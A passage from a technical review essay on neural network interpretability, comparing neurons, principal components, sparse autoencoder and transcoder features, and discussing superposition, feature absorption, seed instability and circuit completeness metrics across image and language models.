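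One could object that a last layer of this kind has little need for superposition. InceptionV1 learned to sort photographs into about 1,000 classes, and its last convolutional layer has 1,024 channels, roughly one per class. Cammarata's experiments with network size partly address this objection. The networks remained broadly readable across a 300-fold range of sizes. Smaller networks used broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than combining unrelated things. Larger networks instead had several neurons for specific cars.

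The original toy model could not have produced this result, because the features in its standard version are independent. A network that lacks room for two such features can only drop one or let them overlap. Real categories have more structure, and "car" is a useful substitute for "hatchback" and "convertible". Elhage and colleagues observed something similar when they made features occur together. If features a and b were always active at the same time and the network had room for only one, it stored their combination, (a + b)/√2, and ignored the difference. A network that is short of room can therefore merge related features or overlap unrelated ones, depending partly on the structure of the data.

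Better training methods do not always make neurons more readable. Zhou and colleagues found that adding batch normalization to AlexNet reduced the number of concepts its neurons matched. The two results come from different networks and measures, but they are a reason not to assume that modern architectures are readable in general.

### Recursive generalization

Cammarata's rival explanation for most of the remaining mixed neurons is recursive generalization. A neuron learns to detect one thing, then also something closely related, and then something related to that. An example is the neuron that went from "iy" to "diy" and then to "do it yourself".

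The idea first appeared in a subsection of a 2021 paper on multimodal neurons, before Cammarata had watched neurons develop during training. Cammarata has since retrained InceptionV1 with its original architecture, which still produces untidy late layers, and followed the least readable neurons. These neurons took on new inputs that were sensibly related to their existing ones, rather than arbitrary.

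Researchers need a dictionary to separate a network's features if the superposition account is right, because the network could have grouped those features in many almost equally good ways. If recursive generalization is the right account, they can instead look for the links between a neuron's inputs.

The weakness of this account is that a long enough chain of small steps can connect almost any two things, so a history that seems reasonable in hindsight is weak evidence. In a better test, judges would examine an early version of a neuron and predict what it will respond to later, choosing from a list that includes random alternatives.

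### From images to language

A language model has to predict specific words, so broad categories are less useful to it than to an image classifier. Knowing that the next word is the surname of a British politician is not enough to predict the surname. A language model also has far more useful features to represent, and many of them are much rarer. The toy model favours superposition under these conditions.

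Experiments on image networks therefore cannot settle the question for language models. For those, Cammarata relies on separate evidence, including the audit in which about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B had one main job. A neuron in superposition should also often add unrelated concepts to the output, but Shone and Dunlap found that this was rare in Llama. However, researchers have reported word pairs that no single neuron isolates, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

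The model that Tigges and colleagues studied may not be a demanding test, because it is a mixture of experts. Elhage and colleagues predicted in 2022 that such models would have less superposition than ordinary ones. Superposition exploits the fact that features are active less often than neurons, and a mixture of experts can exploit the same gap by having many more neurons and using only some of them on each token. Both explanations predict readable neurons in a mixture of experts. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-8B are not mixtures of experts, so results from them are stronger evidence.

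How few neurons a model needs does not directly measure superposition either. inneratom-ai found that the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number needed rose about twentyfold. But a neuron that matters on 10% of tokens could serve one common feature, or about 100 unrelated features that each occur on 0.1% of tokens. To distinguish these cases, researchers have to look at what the neuron does on each of the tokens where it matters.

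### Replies to Cammarata

Newsroomamerica.com reported that some researchers were unconvinced by the essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch and said it does not make the underlying problems easier. The criticism is fair for the claims about language models in general, and Cammarata also calls the essay a working hypothesis. It is less fair for the claims about InceptionV1, because Cammarata changed that network and observed the result.

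Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic view of the field. His estimate and Cammarata's hypothesis could both be correct, because most of a model's neurons might be readable even though nobody has yet read them or traced their connections.

testingthewaters praised the work but pointed out that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether it applies to their unpublished architectures, while thinking it reasonable to expect that at least some of it does. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3, but these are also models whose weights are available.

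### How to tell the two explanations apart

Finding the same odd groupings in several models would not be enough to favor recursive generalization over superposition. *Signal in the Noise*, by Gong, Lai and colleagues, reports that polysemantic structures transfer between models with different architectures and training, and concludes that superposition is not random. Elhage and colleagues' toy networks also grouped features in a predictable way. They tended to place features that occur together at right angles, and to let features that rarely occur together interfere. Two models trained on similar text could therefore arrive at similar groupings under either explanation.

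More useful tests would look for results that only one explanation predicts.

| Test | Superposition | Recursive generalization |
|---|---|---|
| Train narrower versions of a language model on the same text | More neurons combine unrelated things | Neurons cover broader, related categories |
| Follow a mixed neuron through training | New inputs need no link to earlier ones | New inputs extend earlier ones |
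| Retrain on text where two things that share a neuron often occur together | The network tends to separate them | They tend to stay together |
| Look for later units that read a pattern across mixed neurons | Some recover a feature that no single neuron carries | Such units are rare or absent |

Cammarata has run the first two tests on image networks, and the results favour recursive generalization. The third test would need a network with enough room to represent the two things separately, because the toy networks stored features that occur together as a single combination when they ran out of space. The two things would also need to be unlike each other and rarely occur together in the original text. Two kinds of car would be unsuitable, since a network might group them because they are alike or because they occur together.

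The fourth test is the most direct, because it repeats the check that the car-and-dog circuit failed. Researchers would look for a feature spread over neurons that mainly do other things, and for a later unit that responds to that combination of neurons but not to their usual inputs. They would then change the combination and check whether the later unit and the model's output change as predicted. Several clear cases in a language model would be strong evidence for superposition among its neurons. If careful searches found none, even for rare names and facts, the case for it would be much weaker.

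## Whether learned features belong to the model or to the dictionary

Even if a layer stores more features than it has neurons, a dictionary trained on its activations may not recover them. Training optimizes the dictionary to rebuild the activations from a few elements, and many sets of directions can do this about equally well. So a feature with a clear meaning may come from the network or from the way researchers trained the dictionary.

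A feature is more likely to be part of the network if it reappears in dictionaries trained from different random starting values, does not split into several features in a larger dictionary, and matches what the layer computes. This evidence is not conclusive, because a pattern in the text could produce the same feature every time even if the network did not use it.

### Features that split

Bricken and colleagues found that in a larger dictionary, a feature for base64, a way of encoding data as text, split into three features, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. A researcher can still recognize that the three belong together, but this feature splitting makes it unclear which dictionary size gives the network's own features.

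Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, doubt that sparse autoencoders of any size find canonical units. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that its units don't break down into smaller ones.

Stitching tests whether a dictionary is complete by adding features to it from a larger one. The reconstruction usually improved when an added feature carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked, and usually got worse when the smaller dictionary already had a similar feature, because the sum then included the same information twice. In GPT-2 Small, 657 of the 1,536 features in one dictionary had no close match in a dictionary of 768, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". The smaller dictionary had therefore missed some things entirely and described others more coarsely.

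Researchers tested whether features could be broken down further by training a second autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary instead of on the network's activations. This "meta-SAE" rebuilt each of the 49,152 directions from a set of 2,304 simpler ones, using four on average. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that included science, famous people, German, and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

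The sparsity penalty encourages a dictionary to learn compound features, such as one for "blue square". A dictionary can describe three colours and three shapes with six features, two of which are active for a blue square. If it has nine features instead, one for each combination, only one has to be active.

These results are good evidence that features in large dictionaries are not atomic, but they don't show that the Einstein feature is an artefact. The simpler directions explained only 55% of the variance in the original directions. A model may also use both a compound feature and its parts, as in Bushnaq's example of elephants and their attributes. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist.

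### Features with unexpected gaps

Absorption, in which a specific feature takes over part of a general one, is harder to notice than splitting. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a feature in a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B that seemed to detect words starting with S. It was active on most such words but not on "short". A feature for "short" was active instead, and its direction included a small component of "starts with S". When the team removed that component, the "short" feature no longer had a significant effect on the model's ability to name the word's first letter.

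The sparsity penalty is again the reason. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are directions at right angles, each with strength 1. Representing both with separate features takes codes of 1 and 1, for a total of 2. A single feature pointing halfway between them rebuilds the activations just as well with a code of √2, or about 1.41. Training can therefore lower the penalty by switching off the general feature whenever the specific one is active.

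Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four invented features. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one occurred only alongside another. The method can therefore fail even if the theory behind dictionaries is right that every feature is a direction and few are active at once. The team found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones, and changing the size or sparsity didn't eliminate it.

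Researchers still use the spelling task to measure feature splitting and absorption. *Tree SAE* (2026) counts a letter's feature as split if adding another feature makes the letter noticeably easier to detect. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the absorption test from letters to families of concepts.

Absorption matters most when someone uses a feature as a detector. A feature for deception could work on every example a researcher checks but fail to activate on a kind of deception that has its own feature.

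### Features that change with the random seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same model, with the same data in the same order, and changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. They paired the features of two dictionaries so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall. They counted a feature as shared if its input and output directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner.

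For one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model, the two dictionaries shared 42% of their features. For Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of 131,000 features, the figure was 30%. Even among nine Pythia dictionaries trained with different seeds, about 35% of the features in one had no match in any of the other eight. Larger dictionaries shared a smaller fraction of their features, while longer training and the older ReLU design increased the overlap.

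Features without a match were harder to interpret on average, but some were clear, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The other run may have missed a real feature, so disagreement between seeds is stronger evidence that dictionaries are incomplete than that unmatched features are meaningless.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the unstable features matter. The team trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature reappeared across runs, comparing only output directions. The average was about 75%, but most features reappeared in either nearly every run or almost none. Those that rarely reappeared tended to respond to word fragments, punctuation and capitals. Because unstable features are less active, the team removed four of them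 for every stable one, and this still damaged the model's predictions far less than removing the stable features did.

The unstable features also occupied much the same region of activation space in every run. If the dictionaries are dividing one region in different ways, as two people may draw different axes on the same sheet of paper, then the region belongs to the network but the individual directions come from the dictionary. However, the region's effective dimension was around 60% of the whole space, and two random regions of that size would also overlap considerably.

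Choosing stable features may make reconstruction only slightly worse. When the team pooled several dictionaries, kept the features that recurred most often and trained the result briefly, the new dictionary reconstructed activations almost as well as a standard one.

### Problems among the most active features

A dictionary's average quality can hide problems in the features researchers rely on most. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) proposes judging the whole dictionary as a set of "atomic interpretable units". By this standard, a dictionary should cover all the relevant concepts, match features to concepts one to one, have no unused features, and activate only a few features at a time.

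One study evaluated more than 600 autoencoders and ranked features by dominance, the share of the total activation that a feature contributes on an average input. A language model received a description of a feature and ranked three passages by how strongly they activated that feature. It got the whole order right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% for the rest, compared with 16.7% for guessing. The gap between the two groups is small, and it didn't appear in two of the seven autoencoder designs. Still, accuracy matters more for dominant features, because an error about one affects more of an explanation.

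Redundancy was a clearer problem. Judged by output direction, the most dominant features typically had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as the average active feature. Some near-duplicates were active in different contexts but had the same effect, which Zhang and Wang call feature sharding. In one dictionary for Pythia 160M, one feature responded to "the" and another to possessives such as "whose". They were active together only seven times in the sample, but adding either one's output to the model promoted the same word. A researcher tracing that effect would find a different feature depending on the grammar of the sentence.

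These criteria compare features with concepts, using a level of detail that people choose along with the concepts, so they don't directly test whether a feature belongs to the model. A dictionary could meet every criterion and still divide the computation differently from the way the network does.

### Transcoder features that match neurons

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared learned features with the MLP's own parts. They looked for "neuron features", meaning transcoder features that closely match one pole of a single neuron.

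A transcoder feature has one input direction, but a gated neuron has two sets of input weights. When the gate is well open, the neuron's activation is roughly the product g · u. If g and u are similar in size, this product changes fastest along the sum of the two sets of weights for the positive pole and along their difference for the negative pole. A feature counts as a neuron feature if its input direction matches that sum or difference and its output direction matches the same neuron's output vector, both with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7.

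Across 13 open-source transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, neuron features were a minority of the dictionary but were active far more often than other features. With the 0.7 threshold, they made up more than half of all feature activations in the later half of the layers for seven of the 13 transcoders, and 14–59% overall. In a transcoder for Gemma 3 4B, they were 7% of the features in those layers and 53% of the activations.

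The result was weaker in early layers, possibly because early neurons are more polysemantic. In the same Gemma transcoder, neuron features made up 22% of activations in the first half of the layers, and almost none at the very start. At most a third of the early-layer features in the team's attribution graphs were neuron features, so this evidence gives little reason to replace transcoders with neurons in those layers.

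Neuron features were also the most reproducible. The team trained pairs of TopK transcoders with different seeds on one layer of Gemma 3 4B. The layer has 10,240 neurons, or 20,480 poles.

| Dictionary size | Features that recur | Neuron features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

More than 85% of neuron features recurred at every size in the table. Making the dictionary about 30 times larger only about doubled the number of recurring features, which made up about 2% of the largest dictionary. Many of the other features had barely moved from their random starting directions.

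In JumpReLU transcoders, by contrast, about 67,000 features recurred at a size of 262,000, and only 13,000 were neuron features. At least 54,000 features therefore recurred without matching a neuron, which is the paper's strongest evidence that dictionaries can find stable structure beyond neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski do not explain what these features are.

### Matching the layer's computation

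A feature could recur and still not reflect what the layer does. To test whether features reflect the layer, the team used the Jacobian, a table of how much each output of the MLP changes when each input changes slightly. A transcoder also has a Jacobian, and each active feature contributes one piece of it. If the input moves by 0.1 along a feature's input vector of length 1, the feature's contribution to the output moves by 0.1 along its output direction.

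In a late layer of Gemma 3 4B, the Jacobians of the MLP and the transcoder had a cosine similarity of about 0.3. The transcoder's neuron features alone gave the same value, while all its other features together gave about 0.05. Across the late layers, keeping only the most active neurons matched the MLP at least as well as the full transcoder did.

This suggests that the other features add little to a description of how the layer responds to small changes. However, the comparison favours neurons, because the MLP's Jacobian is a sum of terms, one for each neuron. It also covers only small changes. Olah's caution about matching a layer's responses perfectly also applies here.

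Shabalin and Piotrowski studied addition in Llama 3.1 8B, which earlier work had traced to 28 neurons in one layer. They found 87 features in a public dictionary that wrote to the same small subspace, and removing them all reduced accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. Removing only the 63 that closely matched neurons reduced it to 75.2%. Removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect, and the researchers regard those features as artefacts of training. But removing all 87 reduced accuracy much more than removing the 63, so the 24 may carry part of the computation when the others are missing.

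### Better predictions from a worse reconstruction

The team also built a replacement model directly from neurons. In each layer, they kept a few dozen of the most active neuron poles, set the rest to zero and multiplied the result by a trained matrix. This model's predictions were closer to the original's than those of a replacement model using transcoders, although it reconstructed the MLP's output substantially less accurately.

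These results are compatible because reconstruction error counts every difference in the activations, while the predictions depend only on differences that later layers use. Suppose the true activations are (3, 4) and later layers use only the first number. The approximation (3, 0) has a squared error of 16 but leaves the prediction unchanged, while (2, 4) has a squared error of 1 but changes the prediction. A dictionary trained for low reconstruction error may use many features to represent the second number.

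The matrix is needed because removing most neurons changes the size and direction of the output, which disrupts later layers. In Gemma 3 4B, the uncorrected output was a worse reconstruction than using the average. Training adjusted the matrix to improve both the reconstruction and the predictions. The neurons remain the units, but their output vectors are no longer exactly the model's own. The comparison shows that a few dozen neurons per layer carry most of what is needed for the predictions. Because the transcoders received no equivalent correction, it does not show that neurons would still perform better if both methods had the same extra training.

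### What transcoders find that neurons miss

The same paper contains good evidence for learned features. The team took 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security", and looked in the first six layers for the unit that best distinguished each pair from text containing only one of the words. They checked whether the passage that most strongly activated that unit contained the pair. For Gemma 3 4B, it did in 75.6% of cases with transcoder features and 0.0% with neurons.

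The neurons still carried the information, since a classifier that combined eight of them detected the pairs almost perfectly, but the pairs lacked dedicated neurons. The size of the transcoder's advantage depended on its training. For Qwen 3 4B, one design found the pair in 21.7% of cases and a plain TopK transcoder in 2.6%, compared with 0.6% for neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the original model represents the pairs as separate features.

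Transcoder features were also more coherent than neurons at weaker activations. A language model was given ten passages for each of two units and had to assign another passage to the right unit. It was about as accurate for neurons as for transcoder features when the passages came only from the strongest activations, but noticeably less accurate for neurons when they came from the whole activation range.

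A feature that matches a neuron may still improve on it. In one layer, such features were typically active about a third as often as their neurons, so the transcoder may have been selecting each neuron's clearest uses. In another example, Gemma 3 4B used three polysemantic neurons to help translate the Russian word for "red", and the transcoder combined two to four neurons into features specific to red.

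### Plausible results from random networks

A method that finds meaningful features in a trained network should find fewer in one that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia models and on copies with random weights. In many settings, automated descriptions of the features scored about as well for the random copies as for the trained models. Bricken and colleagues had found a clear difference in a one-layer transformer, but in Heap and colleagues' experiments the gap narrowed in larger models.

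Features from trained models may still be real. A random transformer passes on information about which token it received, so a feature for one word can be accurate without reflecting anything learned. But in later layers, features from the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, while those from random models still responded to only one or a few, a difference the usual scores don't detect.

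*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used a trained language model but restricted the dictionary. In one version, every output direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. These dictionaries scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for targeted edits, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for normal ones. The restriction leaves more freedom than it may seem to, because a direction can have a similarity of 0.8 with a random vector and 0.6 with a real feature at right angles to that vector.

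Their more damaging test used artificial activations generated from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. They trained four kinds of autoencoder on these activations. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them among the most common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has found the features that produced the activations.

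Methods other than dictionary learning have this problem too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and, using a standard analysis, found apparent signs of brain activity. The paper collects similar false positives from many interpretability methods, including circuit discovery, and recommends running each method on a randomized network as a control. Those who defend neurons as the basic unit also need such controls, especially when they rely on automated descriptions.

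### Useful without being canonical

Many of these critics still recommend using dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose regard an autoencoder's features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, and Leask and colleagues suggest trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly proposes judging explanations in general by how well they help people predict and control a system.

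This reply works better for some purposes than for others. If a direction reliably makes a model talk about the Golden Gate Bridge, it is useful for steering whether or not another training run would find it. But some researchers have hoped to list all of a model's features and so verify, for example, that it will never lie. That would work only if the dictionary contained every feature in the model. Stitching and the comparisons between seeds show that dictionaries miss features, and absorption means that even a feature in the dictionary can fail to respond when it should.

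## How completeness trades against simplicity

Any explanation shorter than the network itself leaves something out. Dey and colleagues point out that the most complete explanation of a layer is its full equation, but nobody can read it. In Llama-3.1-8B, the equation for a single MLP block contains about 176 million weights. A one-word label for a neuron, such as "Colorado", is easy to understand, but it omits how strongly the neuron responds to each token, what else activates it and what later layers do with its output.

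Researchers work between these extremes and often compare kinds of units by counting how many it takes to account for a given share of what the network does. The count depends on how they measure that share, and several measures are called "completeness".

### What counts as complete

The simplest measure is the share of the variance in a layer's activations that the chosen units explain:

variance explained = variance along the chosen directions / total variance

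If a layer has two neurons with variances of 9 and 1, the first explains 90% of the layer's total variance. This percentage is easy to calculate but doesn't account for what happens after the layer. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* found that a better reconstruction of an MLP's output can give worse predictions. One reason is that a neuron's activation may vary a lot without affecting later layers.

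Ablation measures how removing units changes accuracy or loss. The result depends on which other units are still working, because they may compensate for the missing ones.

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed measuring how much of the network's accuracy survives when later layers receive only the chosen concepts:

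score = (accuracy from the concepts − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of the network − accuracy of guessing)

The accuracy from the concepts is found by training a small extra network to turn the concepts' strengths back into activations. A high score therefore means the concepts contain enough information, but not that the original network uses them in that form.

An example adapted from their paper shows how far this measure can differ from variance explained. Suppose a network takes ten independent switches as input, each on half the time, and outputs whether an odd number are on. Nine of the switches explain 90% of the variance in the input, but someone who knows only those nine can only guess the output, so the score is 0. Adding the tenth switch raises the score to 1.

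### Principal components and neurons in AlexNet

Dey and colleagues compared neurons with principal components in AlexNet, using both variance and ablation. In fc1, the first fully connected layer, 42 principal components explained 80% of the variance. Explaining the same share took the 2,782 highest-variance neurons out of 4,096.

However, principal components are chosen to maximize explained variance. No other set of 42 directions at right angles to one another can explain more, so neurons could at best have tied, in this or any other network. Suppose two neurons each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Either neuron explains 50% of the total, while the first principal component, which weights them equally, explains 95%. Still, the size of the gap shows that the activations of neurons in this layer are strongly correlated.

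The number of components also depends on how much of the variance researchers want to explain. *NISP* (2017), a paper on making networks smaller, reports that explaining 95% of the variance in another fully connected layer of AlexNet required 2,234 components. The two counts come from different layers, so they don't show how the number grows within one layer, but a short list at 80% may become a long one at 95%.

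A principal component is also more complicated than a neuron. Each component in fc1 has a weight for each of the layer's 4,096 neurons, so writing down 42 components takes about 172,000 numbers. This matters if a researcher wants to work out what a component does from its weights, but it matters less for Dey and colleagues' approach, in which people interpret each component from a sequence of images.

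The ablation test gives better evidence because its outcome is not guaranteed. The team removed components and, separately, neurons in order of variance, and measured accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. In most layers, removing the top components reduced accuracy more than removing the same number of top neurons. Part of this difference may arise just because the top components contain more of the layer's activity. The team also ranked neurons by variance, which may not put the most important ones first.

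Principal components also did better than neurons in the team's test with 22 people and shuffled image sequences, most clearly in fc1, fc2 and the second convolutional layer. The test measures readability because people who can't see any order in a sequence can't say what changes along it. So in AlexNet, moving from neurons to principal components improved both completeness and readability by this measure. Completeness trades against simplicity within one set of units, but a better set can improve both.

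These findings don't conflict with Zhou and colleagues' rotation test, which found that AlexNet's neurons matched more concepts than random mixtures of neurons did. Principal components are also mixtures, but they are carefully chosen. Dey and colleagues also recorded activations before the nonlinearity, so their comparison used the neurons' inputs rather than their final activations. They limit their recommendation to "networks like AlexNet", and results for language models differ.

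### Two scores for a circuit

Researchers who study a circuit usually want to know how well it accounts for one behaviour. They choose a quantity m that measures the behaviour, such as how much higher the model scores the right word than the wrong one. They then ablate different sets of units and compare the results:

faithfulness score = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

circuit completeness score = [m(C̄) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

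Here m(M) is the value for the whole model, and m(∅) is the value when every unit under study is ablated. m(C) is the value when only the circuit works normally, and m(C̄) is the value when only the circuit is ablated. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness score of 1 and, confusingly, a circuit completeness score of 0, because none of the behaviour should remain without the circuit.

Suppose that m is 5 for the whole model and 1 when every unit is ablated. The table gives three possible circuits.

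| Circuit | m(C) | m(C̄) | Faithfulness score | Circuit completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains nearly everything relevant | 4.6 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| One of two mechanisms that can each do the whole job | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Omits units that oppose the answer | 7 | −1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

The second circuit would look perfect to anyone who checked only its faithfulness. This is a realistic concern because Shilov and colleagues' group of neurons for vowels after "an" could compensate for the loss of any one member. The third circuit resembles Bushnaq and colleagues' six pieces for "The princess lost", which raised the probability of "her" above its value in the full model. A good faithfulness score is therefore easier to interpret alongside the other score.

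### Subject–verb agreement in 200 neurons

Arora and colleagues used both scores to compare neurons with learned features in Llama 3.1 8B. Given an unfinished sentence such as "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has". The sentences followed four patterns, some of which placed a second noun between the subject and the verb. For each pattern, the team used 300 pairs of sentences that differed in whether the subject was singular or plural, and kept 40 more for testing.

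They estimated how much each unit contributed to the preference, kept the units with the highest estimates and fixed the rest at their average activations. They varied the number of units they kept to see how large a circuit had to be to score well. In this comparison, circuits built from MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than those built from MLP outputs.

At first, neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than sparse autoencoder features. The team then replaced integrated gradients, its first method for estimating each unit's contribution. Integrated gradients moves a unit's activation in steps from its value on one sentence to its value on the paired sentence. It calculates the gradient of the preference at each step, averages the gradients and multiplies the average by the total change in activation. The method took ten backward passes through the model, and earlier work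 had found it noisy in deep networks.

The second method, RelP, needs only one backward pass. It calculates the gradient while holding fixed the attention patterns, the factor by which normalization rescales the residual stream, and the factor by which the Swish function shrinks its input. This simplifies the computation enough that a single gradient better predicts the effect of a large change.

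RelP also corrects for double counting in gated neurons. A neuron with a gate of 4 and a linear input of 3 has an activation of about 11.8. With the Swish factor held fixed, doubling either input would double the activation, so each input appears responsible for all 11.8, for a total of 23.6. RelP halves both contributions to 5.9, so they add up to the actual activation.

With RelP, about 200 neurons gave near-perfect scores on both measures, and the gap between neurons and features closed. RelP helped features in the MLP outputs only slightly and did not help features in the residual stream. Neurons had therefore looked like worse units partly because the older method ranked them badly. The approximations in RelP could not inflate the scores, because the team used RelP only to choose neurons and then tested the circuits in the original model.

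Experiments on two Gemma 2 models supported the main findings. In Llama, explanations built from neurons also needed fewer units when the team chose the units without using paired sentences. This matters because researchers can't construct a matching sentence for every behaviour they want to explain.

Two hundred neurons is a small fraction of the model's approximately 459,000 MLP neurons, but the count excludes the attention blocks. These keep working when the neurons are ablated, so the scores measure only what the neurons contribute. The comparison also favored learned features in one respect, because a feature circuit could include the autoencoder's reconstruction error as an extra unit, even though nobody can interpret it.

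The connections are less sparse than the neurons. The team ranked the connections among the top 1,000 neurons by their influence on the output, and needed about 100,000 of them to reach a faithfulness score above 0.8. A person could read a list of 200 neurons in an afternoon, but not a list that long. RelP did better on connections when it measured only the direct effect of one neuron on another, without paths through neurons in between.

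### From 257 neurons to six groups

Arora and colleagues also tested whether neurons could reproduce the best-known result from cross-layer transcoders, the path from Dallas to Texas to Austin. They wrote 50 questions about state capitals for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For the Dallas question, they kept every neuron whose estimated contribution was at least 0.5% of the combined score of the five most likely next tokens, except for 12 that they excluded by hand, which left 257 neurons.

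The team picked 23 of these neurons with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The groups matched the categories that Lindsey and colleagues had found in a different model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a different kind of unit. The team had seen those categories beforehand, which may have influenced how they chose and sorted the neurons, so the match alone is weak evidence.

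The interventions are stronger evidence. The team multiplied the activations in each group by a constant between −4 and 4. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's top answer in the way the group's name suggested. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Steering the "state" group did not change the top answer.

One neuron in the "say a capital" group had a similar effect across the whole set of questions. Changing its activation alone switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". This is good evidence that a single neuron can have a consistent role in a chain of reasoning.

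Each step towards a simpler account left something out. The 23 neurons are only 9% of those the method found, and the group names don't fit every neuron. One neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group promotes words that end in "un". Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They recommend better ways to group neurons and describe the groups, and have since built an automated system to do this.

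### How many neurons a whole model needs

A circuit for one task covers a narrow part of a model's behaviour. inneratom-ai instead measured how many neurons a model needs to predict ordinary text. They allowed the loss to rise by 2.9%, the same increase Tigges and colleagues found when they removed weak activations, and measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep on each token. The models had between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense, meaning they use all their MLP neurons on every token, and six were mixtures of experts.

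| Dense family | Smallest and largest model | Neurons kept per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M, 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B, 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B, 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B, 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In all four families, the share of neurons a model needed fell with size. In Gemma 3, the number needed still rose, because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest. The two trends support opposite conclusions about whether larger models are simpler. The share indicates how efficiently a model uses its neurons, but the length of an explanation depends on the number. The largest Gemma 3 model needed 286,000 neurons for a single token, an average of about 4,600 in each of its 62 layers.

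Some of the rise may come from how the study set its limit, which allows each model's loss to increase by 2.9%. Larger models usually start with a lower loss, so their allowed increase is smaller in absolute terms. The limit is 0.10 for a model with a loss of 3.5, but only 0.058 for one with a loss of 2.0. Larger models therefore usually have to stay closer to their original predictions.

The counts are also upper limits on how many neurons are needed. The method keeps the neurons with the strongest activations, which do not always affect the output most. A better ranking might reach the same loss with fewer neurons, as RelP did for subject–verb agreement. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* kept only a few dozen neuron poles per layer by training a matrix to correct the output, but did not hold the loss to the same limit.

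### The cost of reconstruction error

Learned features have a similar drawback. When researchers replace a model's activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, the model's predictions get worse because the autoencoder doesn't capture everything in the activations. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured this effect in nine models, five of which appear below.

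| Model | Normal loss | Added loss | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.96 | 0.081 | 2.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.88 | 0.080 | 2.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.73 | 0.089 | 3.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.51 | 0.115 | 4.6% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.97 | 0.238 | 8.0% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the added loss means that the typical probability of the correct token falls by about 8.5%. In Qwen-2.5-7B, much of the added loss seems to come from one direction. When the researchers handled the largest principal component separately and restored it after the reconstruction, the added loss fell by 44% in Qwen-2.5-7B but only 3% in Llama-3.1-8B.

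These increases are close to the 2.9% that inneratom-ai allowed, but the two tests are very different. A dictionary normally covers one layer, whereas inneratom-ai removed neurons throughout the model. Learned features can also give a much shorter description of a layer, because a dictionary uses far fewer units. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet had fewer than 300 active elements per token, compared with the 4,600 neurons in an average layer of the largest Gemma 3 model. With neurons, though, a researcher who needs a more complete account can put the missing ones back. A dictionary's error isn't divided into units, so a researcher has to train a better dictionary or leave the error unexplained.

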